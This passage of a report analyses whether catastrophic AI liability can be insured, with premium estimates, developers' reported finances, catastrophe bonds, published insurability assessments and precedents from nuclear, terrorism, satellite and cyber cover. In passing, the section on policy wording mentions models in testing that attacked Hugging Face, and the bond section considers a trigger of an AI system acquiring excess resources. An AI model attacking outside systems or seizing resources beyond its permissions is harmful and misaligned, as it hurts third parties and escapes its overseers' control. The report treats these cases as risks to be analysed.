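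The check is less reassuring for a layer that pays out as rarely as Case A. Its expected loss is only 0.26% of the $9 billion, so a multiple of 4 to 6 would give investors 1.0–1.5% above the expected loss. The total premium would be $115–161 million, even though investors had put up all $9 billion. They would probably want more, because multiples tend to be higher on bonds with very small expected losses. Still, $743 million looks like a high estimate, and $167 million looks plausible if investors trusted the 1%.

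### What developers could pay

Anthropic's registration statement, which companies must file with American regulators before selling shares to the public, gives the best view of a frontier developer's finances. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports from the filing that revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October.

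A premium of $167 million is 0.2% of $81 billion, and one of $743 million is 0.9%. OpenAI could also afford either premium. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion.

The higher premium, $186 million a quarter, would be harder to pay out of profit. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The premium would have taken 19% of that profit and made the loss a third larger.

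A small developer with annual revenue of $200 million could not afford the same layer, because the $167 million premium would take 84% of that revenue. Halving its risk would lower the premium only slightly, since $144 million of it pays for capital that the insurer needs whoever the customer is. The developer would also have to pay the first $1 billion of any loss itself. It could buy a lower limit, but then most victims of a catastrophe would have no one to collect compensation from.

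For a company of Anthropic's size, the price becomes a problem only at much higher limits. These premiums again assume a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, an α of 1 and a required return of 8%:

| Layer | Premium, a fifth of the capital | Share of $81 billion revenue | Premium, full capital | Share of $81 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 billion | $167 million | 0.2% | $743 million | 0.9% |
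| $1–50 billion | $823 million | 1.0% | $4.0 billion | 4.9% |
| $1–100 billion | $1.6 billion | 2.0% | $8.0 billion | 9.8% |
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | $16 billion | 20% | $80 billion | 99% |

Nearly all of the increase in the premium comes from the cost of capital. When the top of the layer rises from $10 billion to $1 trillion, the expected loss only triples, from $23 million to $69 million.

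A premium could be defined as unpayable if it would take all of the developer's operating profit. Anthropic's operating margin in the second quarter was 8.4%, which would be $6.8 billion a year on revenue of $81 billion. If the insurer holds full capital against the policy, a premium of that size buys cover up to about $86 billion. If the insurer holds only a fifth as much capital for each dollar of cover, the same premium buys up to about $420 billion, but the assumption of a fifth stops being valid well below that amount. A $420 billion claim would use up more than half of the world's reinsurance capital, and no portfolio of hurricane and earthquake risks is large enough to make that a modest addition. The $86 billion figure is therefore more realistic, though even that would be too high in a year like the third quarter, when Anthropic had no operating profit.

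Prices in Case B depend on the sub-limit for shared failures. Ordinary claims from the 10,000 deployers cost $100 million a year, or $10,000 per deployer. Suppose that once a century a shared failure also costs 5,000 of them $1 million each. If the insurer covers this in full and holds capital against all $10 billion of its limits, each deployer pays $95,000 a year. A $100,000 sub-limit reduces the price to $18,500. Many businesses might pay $18,500 for $1 million of cover, but few would pay $95,000. Case C has no limit, so the insurer can't calculate how much capital would be enough.

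### Paying losses out of their own money

A developer that can afford the premium may not want the policy. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the filing quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has since raised $107 billion more from its share offering and a private sale of shares. A company with that much money could survive a $9 billion loss, and might see little reason to pay an insurer $167 million a year to take on an expected loss of $23 million.

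Not all of this money is available, however, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, according to Financial Express. A catastrophe could also drive away customers and investors, reducing the company's income just when it had to pay damages. Insurance would protect victims better than relying on the developer's cash, which may be gone by the time they win in court.

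A partial answer is a captive, an insurance company that a business sets up to cover its own risks and that keeps the money apart from the business's other funds. OpenAI discussed creating one, according to the Financial Times report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, but told the newspaper that it did not have one. A captive doesn't spread risk, because all its money comes from the company it insures. If OpenAI put $500 million into one, the captive could pay claims up to that amount, and OpenAI would owe the rest.

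Several developers could instead own an insurer together. Trout and colleagues suggest such a mutual, among other options, for the largest losses. Suppose five developers share one fund of $9 billion. Each would pay a fifth of the $720 million capital charge, or $144 million, the same as with the diversified reinsurer. But the fund can pay out its $9 billion only once. If each developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe a year, independent of the others, two or more will have one in the same year about once in a thousand years. A weakness common to all their models would make that more likely.

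### What insurers sell

Developers can buy much less cover than this. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which summarises the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had $300 million of cover, though sources disagreed about whether it had even that much. The reported figure, from October 2025, is about 3% of the Case A layer. OpenAI may have bought more cover since.

Munich Re insures errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's insurance broking arm, also said there was too little capacity, but that this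 was changing.

Both men's companies make money from AI insurance, so they have reason to publicise unmet demand. But Testudo would earn more by selling a multibillion-dollar policy than by talking about the lack of one, which makes Lewin-Smith's statement more credible. He did not say what price the developers would accept.

Developers buy small policies partly for reasons other than the payout. Insurers often test a model before they cover it, and a policy shows regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. A $50 million policy can provide that reassurance even when the developer could owe $50 billion, so sales of small policies are weak evidence of what developers would pay for large ones.

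The wording can reduce the cover further. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes AI policies that apply only to a model named in the contract and used for its stated purpose, and others that exclude systems whose behavior the policyholder can't explain. The first kind would not cover a model still in testing, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and the second might not cover any frontier model. Ordinary liability policies are also becoming less useful as a fallback, since insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

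Anthropic told prospective shareholders that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list risks very broadly in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. The statement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic expects to bear large losses itself than that it sought billions in coverage and insurers refused.

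Capacity also depends on which catastrophe Anthropic had in mind, since the industry could pay a $9 billion claim but not a $10 trillion one. For losses between the two, a lack of expertise may limit coverage before a lack of capital does, because insurers with capital to spare will not commit it to a risk they cannot judge.

### Could AI catastrophe bonds reveal a price?

AI catastrophe bonds would bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. According to AI Frontiers, they would also provide information about the size of the risk. If the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

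In the AI Frontiers proposal, the market would start small, with five developers each paying about $10 million a year. At a coupon of 10–14%, their $50 million would support roughly $350–500 million of cover, which AI Frontiers expects could grow to $3–5 billion within years. The $10 million is a guess at what developers would be willing to spend, and Anthropic could pay many times that. But at the same coupon, the whole Case A layer would cost $900 million to $1.26 billion a year, more than any of the premiums calculated for it above. The difference comes mostly from the assumed expected loss. For Case A with α = 1, an expected loss of 2% would mean a 7.8% chance of a catastrophe each year.

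The price of this layer would be weak evidence of the probability of a catastrophe. If investors want 8% above the expected loss, the coupon is 8.03% when the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, 8.26% when it is 1% and 9.28% when it is 5%. Someone who saw a coupon of 8.26% couldn't tell whether investors thought the chance was 1% and wanted 8%, or thought it was 0.1% and wanted 8.23%. Coupons on bonds covering smaller, more frequent losses would be better evidence, because the expected loss would be a larger part of the coupon.

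Weak demand would also be ambiguous, because a bond might fail to sell even if everyone agreed that a catastrophe was very unlikely. AI Frontiers points out that an AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI companies' shares, so the bonds would lose money just when many investors were losing money elsewhere. Investors could hedge by betting against technology shares, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

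A more basic objection is that investors know less than the developer selling the bond. The developer has seen its own test results and near misses, and it chooses when to sell. It could discover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, keep quiet about it, and immediately sell a bond whose price didn't account for that risk. Securities law punishes companies that hide important facts from investors, but it can't make a developer share its engineers' hunch that a safeguard is fragile. Investors who expect to be at a disadvantage will ask for a higher coupon, so the price would partly reflect their suspicion. The higher coupon would also drive careful developers away, which brings back adverse selection.

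The proposal would address this with a published, independent index of each developer's safety practices, based on audits. Developers that score badly would pay a higher coupon. The index would narrow the gap if auditors could see what the developer's staff see. AI Frontiers compares it to credit ratings, but before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the issuers of mortgage securities gave top grades to securities that later collapsed. A regulator could also require every developer to issue bonds on a fixed date, so that none could choose its timing. And a developer could keep the riskiest part of each bond, so that the developer would lose money before investors did.

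The event that makes investors pay, called the trigger, affects how much the developer's inside knowledge matters. If the bond pays when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set amount, one developer's inside knowledge matters less, but that developer gains less by being careful. A trigger based on court judgments tracks the developer's actual liability, but it could tie up investors' money for years. A measurable technical event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but the bond might pay when nobody had been harmed or fail to pay when many people had. AI Frontiers suggests a combination in which a technical event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who receives it.

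So the bonds look more promising as a source of capital than as a way to measure risk. They keep the money outside the insurer, which avoids the accounting, tax and takeover problems that Jaffee and Russell described, and they let investors with broad portfolios each take a small share of the risk. But someone still has to persuade those investors that the expected loss is closer to 0.26% than to 2%.

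### Unaffordable or unavailable

Cover is unaffordable if an insurer quotes a price that the buyer can't or won't pay, and unavailable if no insurer will quote. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic warned of both possibilities in its filing, saying it may be unable to get some AI cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

The difference between refusing to quote and quoting too high a price is partly one of degree. Some insurer would probably cover $9 billion of AI losses for $5 billion a year, but no developer would pay that. The difference still matters in practice because the remedies differ. A subsidy or a larger pool of capital can help when the price is too high. An insurer that won't quote because it can't see how a developer runs its tests needs access to the developer first.

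For large developers, Case A cover seems affordable but unavailable. Every premium calculated here for the layer is below 2% of Anthropic's current revenue, even at the coupon that AI Frontiers assumes, yet the largest specialist limits are $50 million. The twenty reinsurers in the earlier example could supply the layer without a new source of capital, but they would have to agree on the wording and price and trust that they had not already taken on the same risk through other policies. Trout and colleagues believe that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates on shared data, standards and models.

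For a small developer, the same layer would stay unaffordable even if insurers began to offer it.

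## Comparing published verdicts, and past risks that failed the test

Seven published assessments of whether insurers can cover AI differ in their conclusions. None evaluates a policy like the one in Case A. Most are about businesses that use AI, so they are a better check on Case B.

### Seven assessments

Selby gave the oldest of these verdicts in *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms* (May 2024). He sorted harms by the number of claims they would cause, the size of those claims and how correlated they would be. He expected insurers to cover a chatbot's occasional wrong answer without difficulty. But he thought some harms might be uninsurable, such as those from an attack on a developer's supply chain that could switch off the safeguards for all its customers. To illustrate the size of such harms, he supposed that a fault hurt 20 million ChatGPT users and cost insurers $10,000 for each, or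 $200 billion in total. That total is right only if every victim has a policy that pays.

Jia and colleagues produced the most detailed scoring, for the Geneva Association in October 2025. They assessed all nine of Berliner's criteria, and three stood out as violated: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. They were less worried about loss frequency, because they expect enough claims in the medium term to estimate it. They graded generative AI in ordinary business use and left wider harms to society, such as election deepfakes, for separate study. In *Insights*, an article for actuaries, Eling, Jia and Wang restate the assessment and add that insurance might encourage reckless use of AI.

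Shu Li and Michael Faure examine the question under European law in *The Insurability of AI-related Risks* (2025). According to Jia and colleagues, they argue that clear legal definitions and rules that presume a defect or a causal link would make claims more predictable, and that legal duties on AI companies would reduce moral hazard and adverse selection. The European Commission has since withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and includes such presumptions, applies to products put on the market from December 2026.

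Leung and colleagues applied their six criteria to eight AI threats. Hallucination and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data diverges from the training data) pass all six. Dependence on a few foundation models fails the criteria of independence, a bounded maximum loss and economic feasibility.

Martin Eling's *Understanding AI risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction. According to Homeland Security Newswire, he considers operational errors, some liability claims and AI-enabled cyber incidents manageable if their causes are clear and their losses limited. He thinks it is much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme scenarios with little data.

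CSIS, a Washington think tank, reused the Geneva Association's scoring in 2026 and concluded that traditional insurance cannot price generative AI with confidence. In September 2026, RAND published a study of how insurers are responding and how AI losses could accumulate.

| Assessment | Risk tested | Criteria | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selby, May 2024 | Four classes of generative AI harm | Berliner's nine, all required | Judgment from examples | Limited harms insurable; highly correlated disasters perhaps not |
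| Jia and colleagues, October 2025 | Generative AI in business | Berliner's nine | Judgment, informed by interviews and a survey of 600 firms | Three criteria violated; cover possible with new products |
| Li and Faure, 2025 | AI risks under EU law | Legal and causal certainty, moral hazard, adverse selection | Legal analysis | Clearer law should make AI more insurable |
| Leung and colleagues, May 2026 | 55 AI threats, eight of them scored | Six, condensed from Berliner | Coding of public material on 26 products and exclusions | Everyday failures insurable; shared-model failure beyond conventional cover |
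| CSIS, 2026 | Generative AI in American business | Berliner's nine, as the Geneva Association scored them | Policy analysis | Three criteria failed; federal help needed |
| Eling, 2026 | AI risk in general | A framework for insurability | Literature and four incident databases | Limited losses manageable; systemic and extreme ones much harder |
| RAND, September 2026 | AI-related business losses | None scored; insurers' responses compared | Review of incidents, lawsuits, state laws and filings | Fragmented market; harms fit existing lines poorly |

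CSIS's list of the three failures has loss frequency where the original, by Jia and colleagues, has average loss. The difference matters because rare losses and very large losses need different remedies. CSIS's first recommendation, a national database of AI incidents, would help insurers learn how often losses happen and what they cost, but it would not make the losses smaller. CSIS also counts the other criteria under strain as five in one place and six in another.

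### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the teams grading categories of different breadth. Jia and colleagues gave generative AI a single grade for maximum loss, which covers both an invented footnote and a medical model that misdiagnoses patients across a whole health system. Leung and colleagues graded hallucination separately and judged its maximum loss bounded because each policy has a limit. They graded what the insurer would pay, while Jia and colleagues graded the harm. These amounts can be very different, as the $40 billion medical example showed.

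The verdicts also differ on independence, which Berliner put in the same criterion as randomness. In their scoring table, Jia and colleagues mainly discuss whether AI failures are random, and they do not count the criterion among the three violations. Yet elsewhere they warn that AI losses are more correlated than traditional ones and can spread quickly from one policyholder to another. Leung and colleagues grade the two requirements separately, so the failure of a shared model meets the randomness requirement but not the independence requirement. Separate grades are more useful for judging Case B.

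Selby is also stricter, writing that a risk that fails any of the nine criteria is likely to be uninsurable. Jia and colleagues offer their grades as a basis for discussion and expect insurers to cover much of the risk anyway.

Some of Leung and colleagues' passing grades have a different problem because they depend on the market the grades are meant to explain. They judge cover for hallucination economically feasible because several insurers quote a price for it. Those quotes are good evidence that the cover exists, but a grade based on them cannot also predict which risks insurers will cover.

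The team's evidence of cover comes from product pages and other public material. Insurers take a public position on 461 combinations of threat and product, and they claim to cover the threat in 52.7% of them. The team treats this share as an upper bound, because the contracts may cover less than the marketing suggests. In a companion study of 3,054 reported incidents, it found little relation between the threats insurers advertise cover for and those that occur. Insurers advertise seven products as covering model drift, which had no recorded incidents, but only three as covering deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

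Some of these authors also have a commercial interest in the answer. Selby works for Privcore, a consultancy, and writes that uninsurable AI risks create opportunities for risk consultants. The Geneva Association's members run insurance companies, and the chair of the Dutch insurer Achmea sponsored its report. The report concludes that AI is hard to insure but that new products can help, which favors insurers that want to sell those products. Leung and colleagues state that they have no financial interest in the insurers they discuss.

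CSIS and RAND are nonprofits, though CSIS takes donations from companies as well as governments. Li, Faure and Eling are academics and do not sell insurance, but Li and Faure published in the Geneva Association's journal and Eling contributed to its report.

Agreement between these assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because Eling helped with the scoring that CSIS reused and had previously applied Berliner's criteria to microinsurance and cyber risk. When the assessments agree that information asymmetry is a serious problem, that agreement largely reflects one judgment.

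### Are the conditions necessary?

Scoring a risk this way makes sense only if failing a criterion makes cover less likely. The insurance economist Joan Schmit challenged the textbook version of this idea in *A New View of the Requisites of Insurability* (1986), arguing that the usual requisites are not strictly necessary because insurers cover risks that lack them.

Ordinary insurance provides some evidence that insurability doesn't require a particular frequency of claims per policy. Selby reproduces Australian data for 2014–2022 in which about one employers' liability policy in four led to a claim each year, compared with one compulsory third-party policy in 650. Insurers paid out almost the same share of their premiums in both lines, 78.6% and 78.5%. But both lines have enough policies to produce many claims overall, and an insurer of AI catastrophes would not have enough.

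Nuclear power, terrorism, satellites and cyberattacks are harder tests of Schmit's argument, because each failed at least one condition that seemed essential.

### Nuclear power plants

In 1957 an American government study estimated that a severe accident at a nuclear plant could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers were together willing to provide $60 million of liability cover per plant, less than 1% of that damage. They had almost no plants to insure and no loss history. The risk therefore failed the insurability criteria for maximum possible loss, number of policyholders and ability to estimate a probability.

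Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before any major American accident. Operators bought the $60 million of private cover, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped liability for an accident at the total. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with retrospective premiums, which operators pay only after an accident. By 1982 there were enough reactors for these premiums to replace the government's share completely.

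Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operator of every reactor in the country owes up to about $158 million per reactor, payable at no more than $24.7 million a year. About 95 reactors contribute, so their payments could total roughly $15 billion. The site's insurance brings the total to about $15.5 billion, before a possible 5% surcharge. Liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

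Private insurers therefore cover only about 3% of the total. Operators promise to pay the rest, but they don't have to set the money aside in advance. No accident has come close to using this second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers covered nuclear liability despite having few policyholders and no loss record, which supports Schmit, but only up to an amount they could afford to lose, which supports Berliner.

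### Terrorism after 2001

Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers usually covered terrorism without charging separately for it. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion. Insurers concluded that terrorism losses could be enormous and highly correlated, and that attackers would adapt to any defence. Reinsurers withdrew first, and the exclusions mentioned earlier followed.

Some cover remained available at a very high price. *Challenges for Terrorism Risk Insurance in the United States* (2004), by Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan, reports that Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover before the attacks. Afterwards, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year, 55 times the premium for a fifth of the cover.

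The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by limiting their losses, and it requires them to offer terrorism cover to businesses. Under its current terms, once an attack costs the industry more than $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. The deductible is 20% of the insurer's premiums in the relevant lines for the previous year. The scheme stops paying when losses reach $100 billion in a year. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover some of its costs by surcharging policyholders later.

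Insurers were no better at estimating the chance of an attack in 2003 than in 2001, but they would have to pay less if they were wrong. In surveys by the broker Marsh, about 60% of large American companies bought the cover. The government paid no claims in the scheme's first two decades, so nobody knows how well it would work after a major attack.

Under the scheme, insurers whose property policies generally exclude nuclear, biological and chemical losses can also exclude them from terrorism cover, and most do. Workers' compensation is the main exception, because state laws do not allow such exclusions. The terrorism precedent is therefore weakest for an AI-assisted biological attack, one of the events most likely to cause a societal-scale loss.

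### Satellite launches

Satellite insurance has existed since the 1960s, even though it fails the conditions that call for many similar policyholders and moderate losses. Insurers cover only a few dozen launches a year, and a single failure can cost them hundreds of millions of dollars.

Suppose insurers cover 30 satellite launches a year. Each satellite is worth $300 million, and each launch has an independent 5% chance of failing. The insurers expect $450 million of claims a year, with a standard deviation of about $360 million. If they charge 10% of each satellite's value, they collect $900 million. Before expenses, they lose money in about one year in 16, when four or more launches fail.

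That is volatile, but much less so than Case A, where the standard deviation for five developers was more than four times the expected loss. Satellite insurers can also learn from their results, because at these rates they would see about 15 failures in a decade. An insurer of five developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, would wait an average of 20 years for one.

Several other features help make satellites insurable. The insurer and the operator agree on the satellite's value in advance, which caps the loss. Many insurers each take a small share of a launch, and the operator gives them detailed engineering information. Insurers also adjust prices quickly. In 2023, claims on two Viasat satellites came to about $770 million, more than the whole market collected in premiums that year. Some insurers left and others raised their rates, but the market survived.

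Damage to people on the ground is a closer match for Case A, because it involves liability to outsiders. Under a 1988 American law, launch companies have to insure this liability up to the greatest loss that regulators consider reasonably probable, with a cap of $500 million. Private insurers took only this lower layer, and the law provided for the government to pay claims above it, up to a further limit and subject to approval by Congress.

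### Cyberattacks

Writers on AI cite cyber insurance most often as a precedent, and it allows a direct test of Berliner's criteria because researchers scored it early. In *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (2015), Christian Biener, Martin Eling and Jan Hendrik Wirfs examined 994 cyber losses from a database of operational losses. They found serious problems with correlated losses, scarce data and information asymmetry, considered cover limits too low, and warned that these problems would hinder a sustainable market.

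Cyber insurance premiums worldwide have since grown to almost $16 billion a year despite the pessimistic score, but the problems the researchers identified did shape the market. Selby reports that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused $10 billion of losses, of which insurers covered $3 billion, and led to many claims under silent cover. Insurers responded with exclusions. As ransomware claims rose, they raised prices, lowered limits and demanded better security. By 2021 they were passing more than 45% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers.

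Some customers decided the cover was no longer worth the money. Selby cites a World Economic Forum finding that the number of organisations with cyber insurance had fallen by 24% since 2022. According to CSIS, the market took about 20 years to mature. The criteria therefore identified the weaknesses of cyber cover well but were a poor guide to whether insurers would sell it.

If AI catastrophes are as large as people fear, the growth of cyber insurance is weak evidence that insurers will cover them. Biener and colleagues saw no great problem with the size of cyber losses, which averaged about $41 million in their data, compared with about $100 million for other operational losses. Jia and colleagues found that generative AI violates both criteria on the size of losses. The findings differ partly because Biener and colleagues measured past losses, while Jia and colleagues imagined future ones.

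### How the exceptions worked

Schmit was right that insurers can do without the textbook conditions. A defender of those conditions can reply that in all four markets, insurers, policyholders or the government compensated for the missing ones. The Price-Anderson Act capped nuclear liability and pooled the losses above the private insurance layer. The federal government took on most of the worst terrorism losses. Satellite insurers fixed the amount at risk and divided it among themselves, and cyber insurers wrote limits and exclusions into their contracts.

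This reply is convincing, but it makes the list less useful for prediction. If a policy limit is enough to satisfy the criterion on maximum loss, almost any risk can satisfy it. A failing grade then means that insurers will offer less cover than buyers want unless someone else takes part of the loss, rather than that they will offer none.

All four precedents ended with a working market, so they are also a biased sample. Insurance against business closures in a pandemic is a counterexample. Munich Re and Marsh launched a product for it in 2018 and found almost no buyers before COVID-19. In 2020 members of Congress proposed a federal backstop modelled on the terrorism scheme and capped at $750 billion, but the bill did not pass. Most businesses still have no such cover, even though insurers had the contract wording and Congress had a model to copy.

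### Which devices would work for AI

The device that transfers most easily is the policy limit, which Cases A and B can use and Case C, by definition, cannot.

| Device | Case A: one developer, $1–10 billion | Case B: 10,000 deployers | Case C: unlimited societal-scale loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and exclusions, as in cyber | Works; already part of the case | Works, but removes much of the cover for shared failures | Contradicts the case |
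| Small shares and detailed disclosure, as for satellites | Works if developers open their records | Shares help; detailed disclosure costs too much per deployer | Losses exceed all the shares combined |
| Retrospective premiums, as for nuclear plants | Works for large developers only | Works poorly, because many of the payers are victims | Covers a small fraction |
| Federal reinsurance, as for terrorism | Possible, but weakens the insurer's reason to monitor | Good fit for shared failures | Covers losses only up to its cap |

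Satellite insurers divide a risk among themselves, which would also suit Case A well, and the twenty reinsurers in the earlier example would do much the same. Agreed values would not work, because nobody can agree in advance how much a developer will owe to strangers. The policy limit caps what the insurer pays, but the parties may still spend years in court over how much of that limit is due.

Retrospective premiums would remove one of Case A's largest costs, the capital charge, which was $720 million a year if the insurer had to hold $9 billion of capital. Five developers could instead promise to pay $1.8 billion each after a catastrophe, and pay almost nothing in years without one. On a schedule like the nuclear industry's, each would pay about $280 million a year for more than six years.

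A company of Anthropic's size could afford that in normal times. For the small developer with annual revenue of $200 million, the full amount would be nine years' revenue. The nuclear scheme works better because it divides the bill among about 95 reactors, and each operator must show regulators it could pay its yearly instalment. But a nuclear accident might lead governments to shut other plants, as Japan did after Fukushima in 2011, so operators could owe money just as their income stopped. AI developers would run the same risk if a catastrophe led governments to withdraw similar models.

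In Case B, retrospective premiums would collect much of the money from the companies they are meant to help. If a shared failure cost 5,000 of the 10,000 deployers $1 million each, the $5 billion bill would come to $500,000 per deployer. Half of the payers would be victims, who would each receive $1 million and owe half of it back. Many smaller companies could not pay.

Federal reinsurance suits Case B better. Suppose the insurer collects $1 billion a year in the relevant lines, and the government offers the same terms as for terrorism. The insurer pays a $200 million deductible and 20% of the remaining $4.8 billion, for a total of $1.16 billion. The government pays the other $3.84 billion, and the deployers receive full compensation. With the $100,000 sub-limit, they would have received only $500 million in total. Taxpayers would still bear whatever part of the $3.84 billion the government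 did not later recover.

The same terms would suit Case A less well, because a developer affects the chance of a catastrophe much more than an office owner affects the chance of a terrorist attack. In the earlier example, a $50 million precaution saved the insurer $54 million in expected claims. If the government paid 80% of those claims, the insurer would save only $10.8 million, ignoring its deductible, and could no longer afford a discount large enough to persuade the developer to take the precaution. Leung and colleagues rate moral hazard higher for a government backstop than for any other arrangement they compare. The government could charge developers a fee based on their precautions, but it would then need to inspect developers as closely as an insurer would.

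Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, after backup providers, mutual insurers, reinsurance pools and catastrophe bonds, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. The terrorism scheme fits this pattern, since Congress passed it 14 months after the attacks. Price-Anderson is an exception, because Congress wanted a nuclear industry and companies would not build plants without protection. CSIS similarly proposes that Congress prepare an AI backstop on the Price-Anderson model so that a lack of insurance does not slow adoption. But frontier developers have gone ahead without much insurance, so Congress has less reason to protect them in advance than it had with nuclear companies in the 1950s.

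Even these public schemes are small relative to Case C. The nuclear scheme's $15.5 billion would cover about a quarter of the $60 billion loss from a faulty update. The terrorism scheme's $100 billion ceiling exceeds that loss but is only 1% of the $10 trillion loss from a pandemic.
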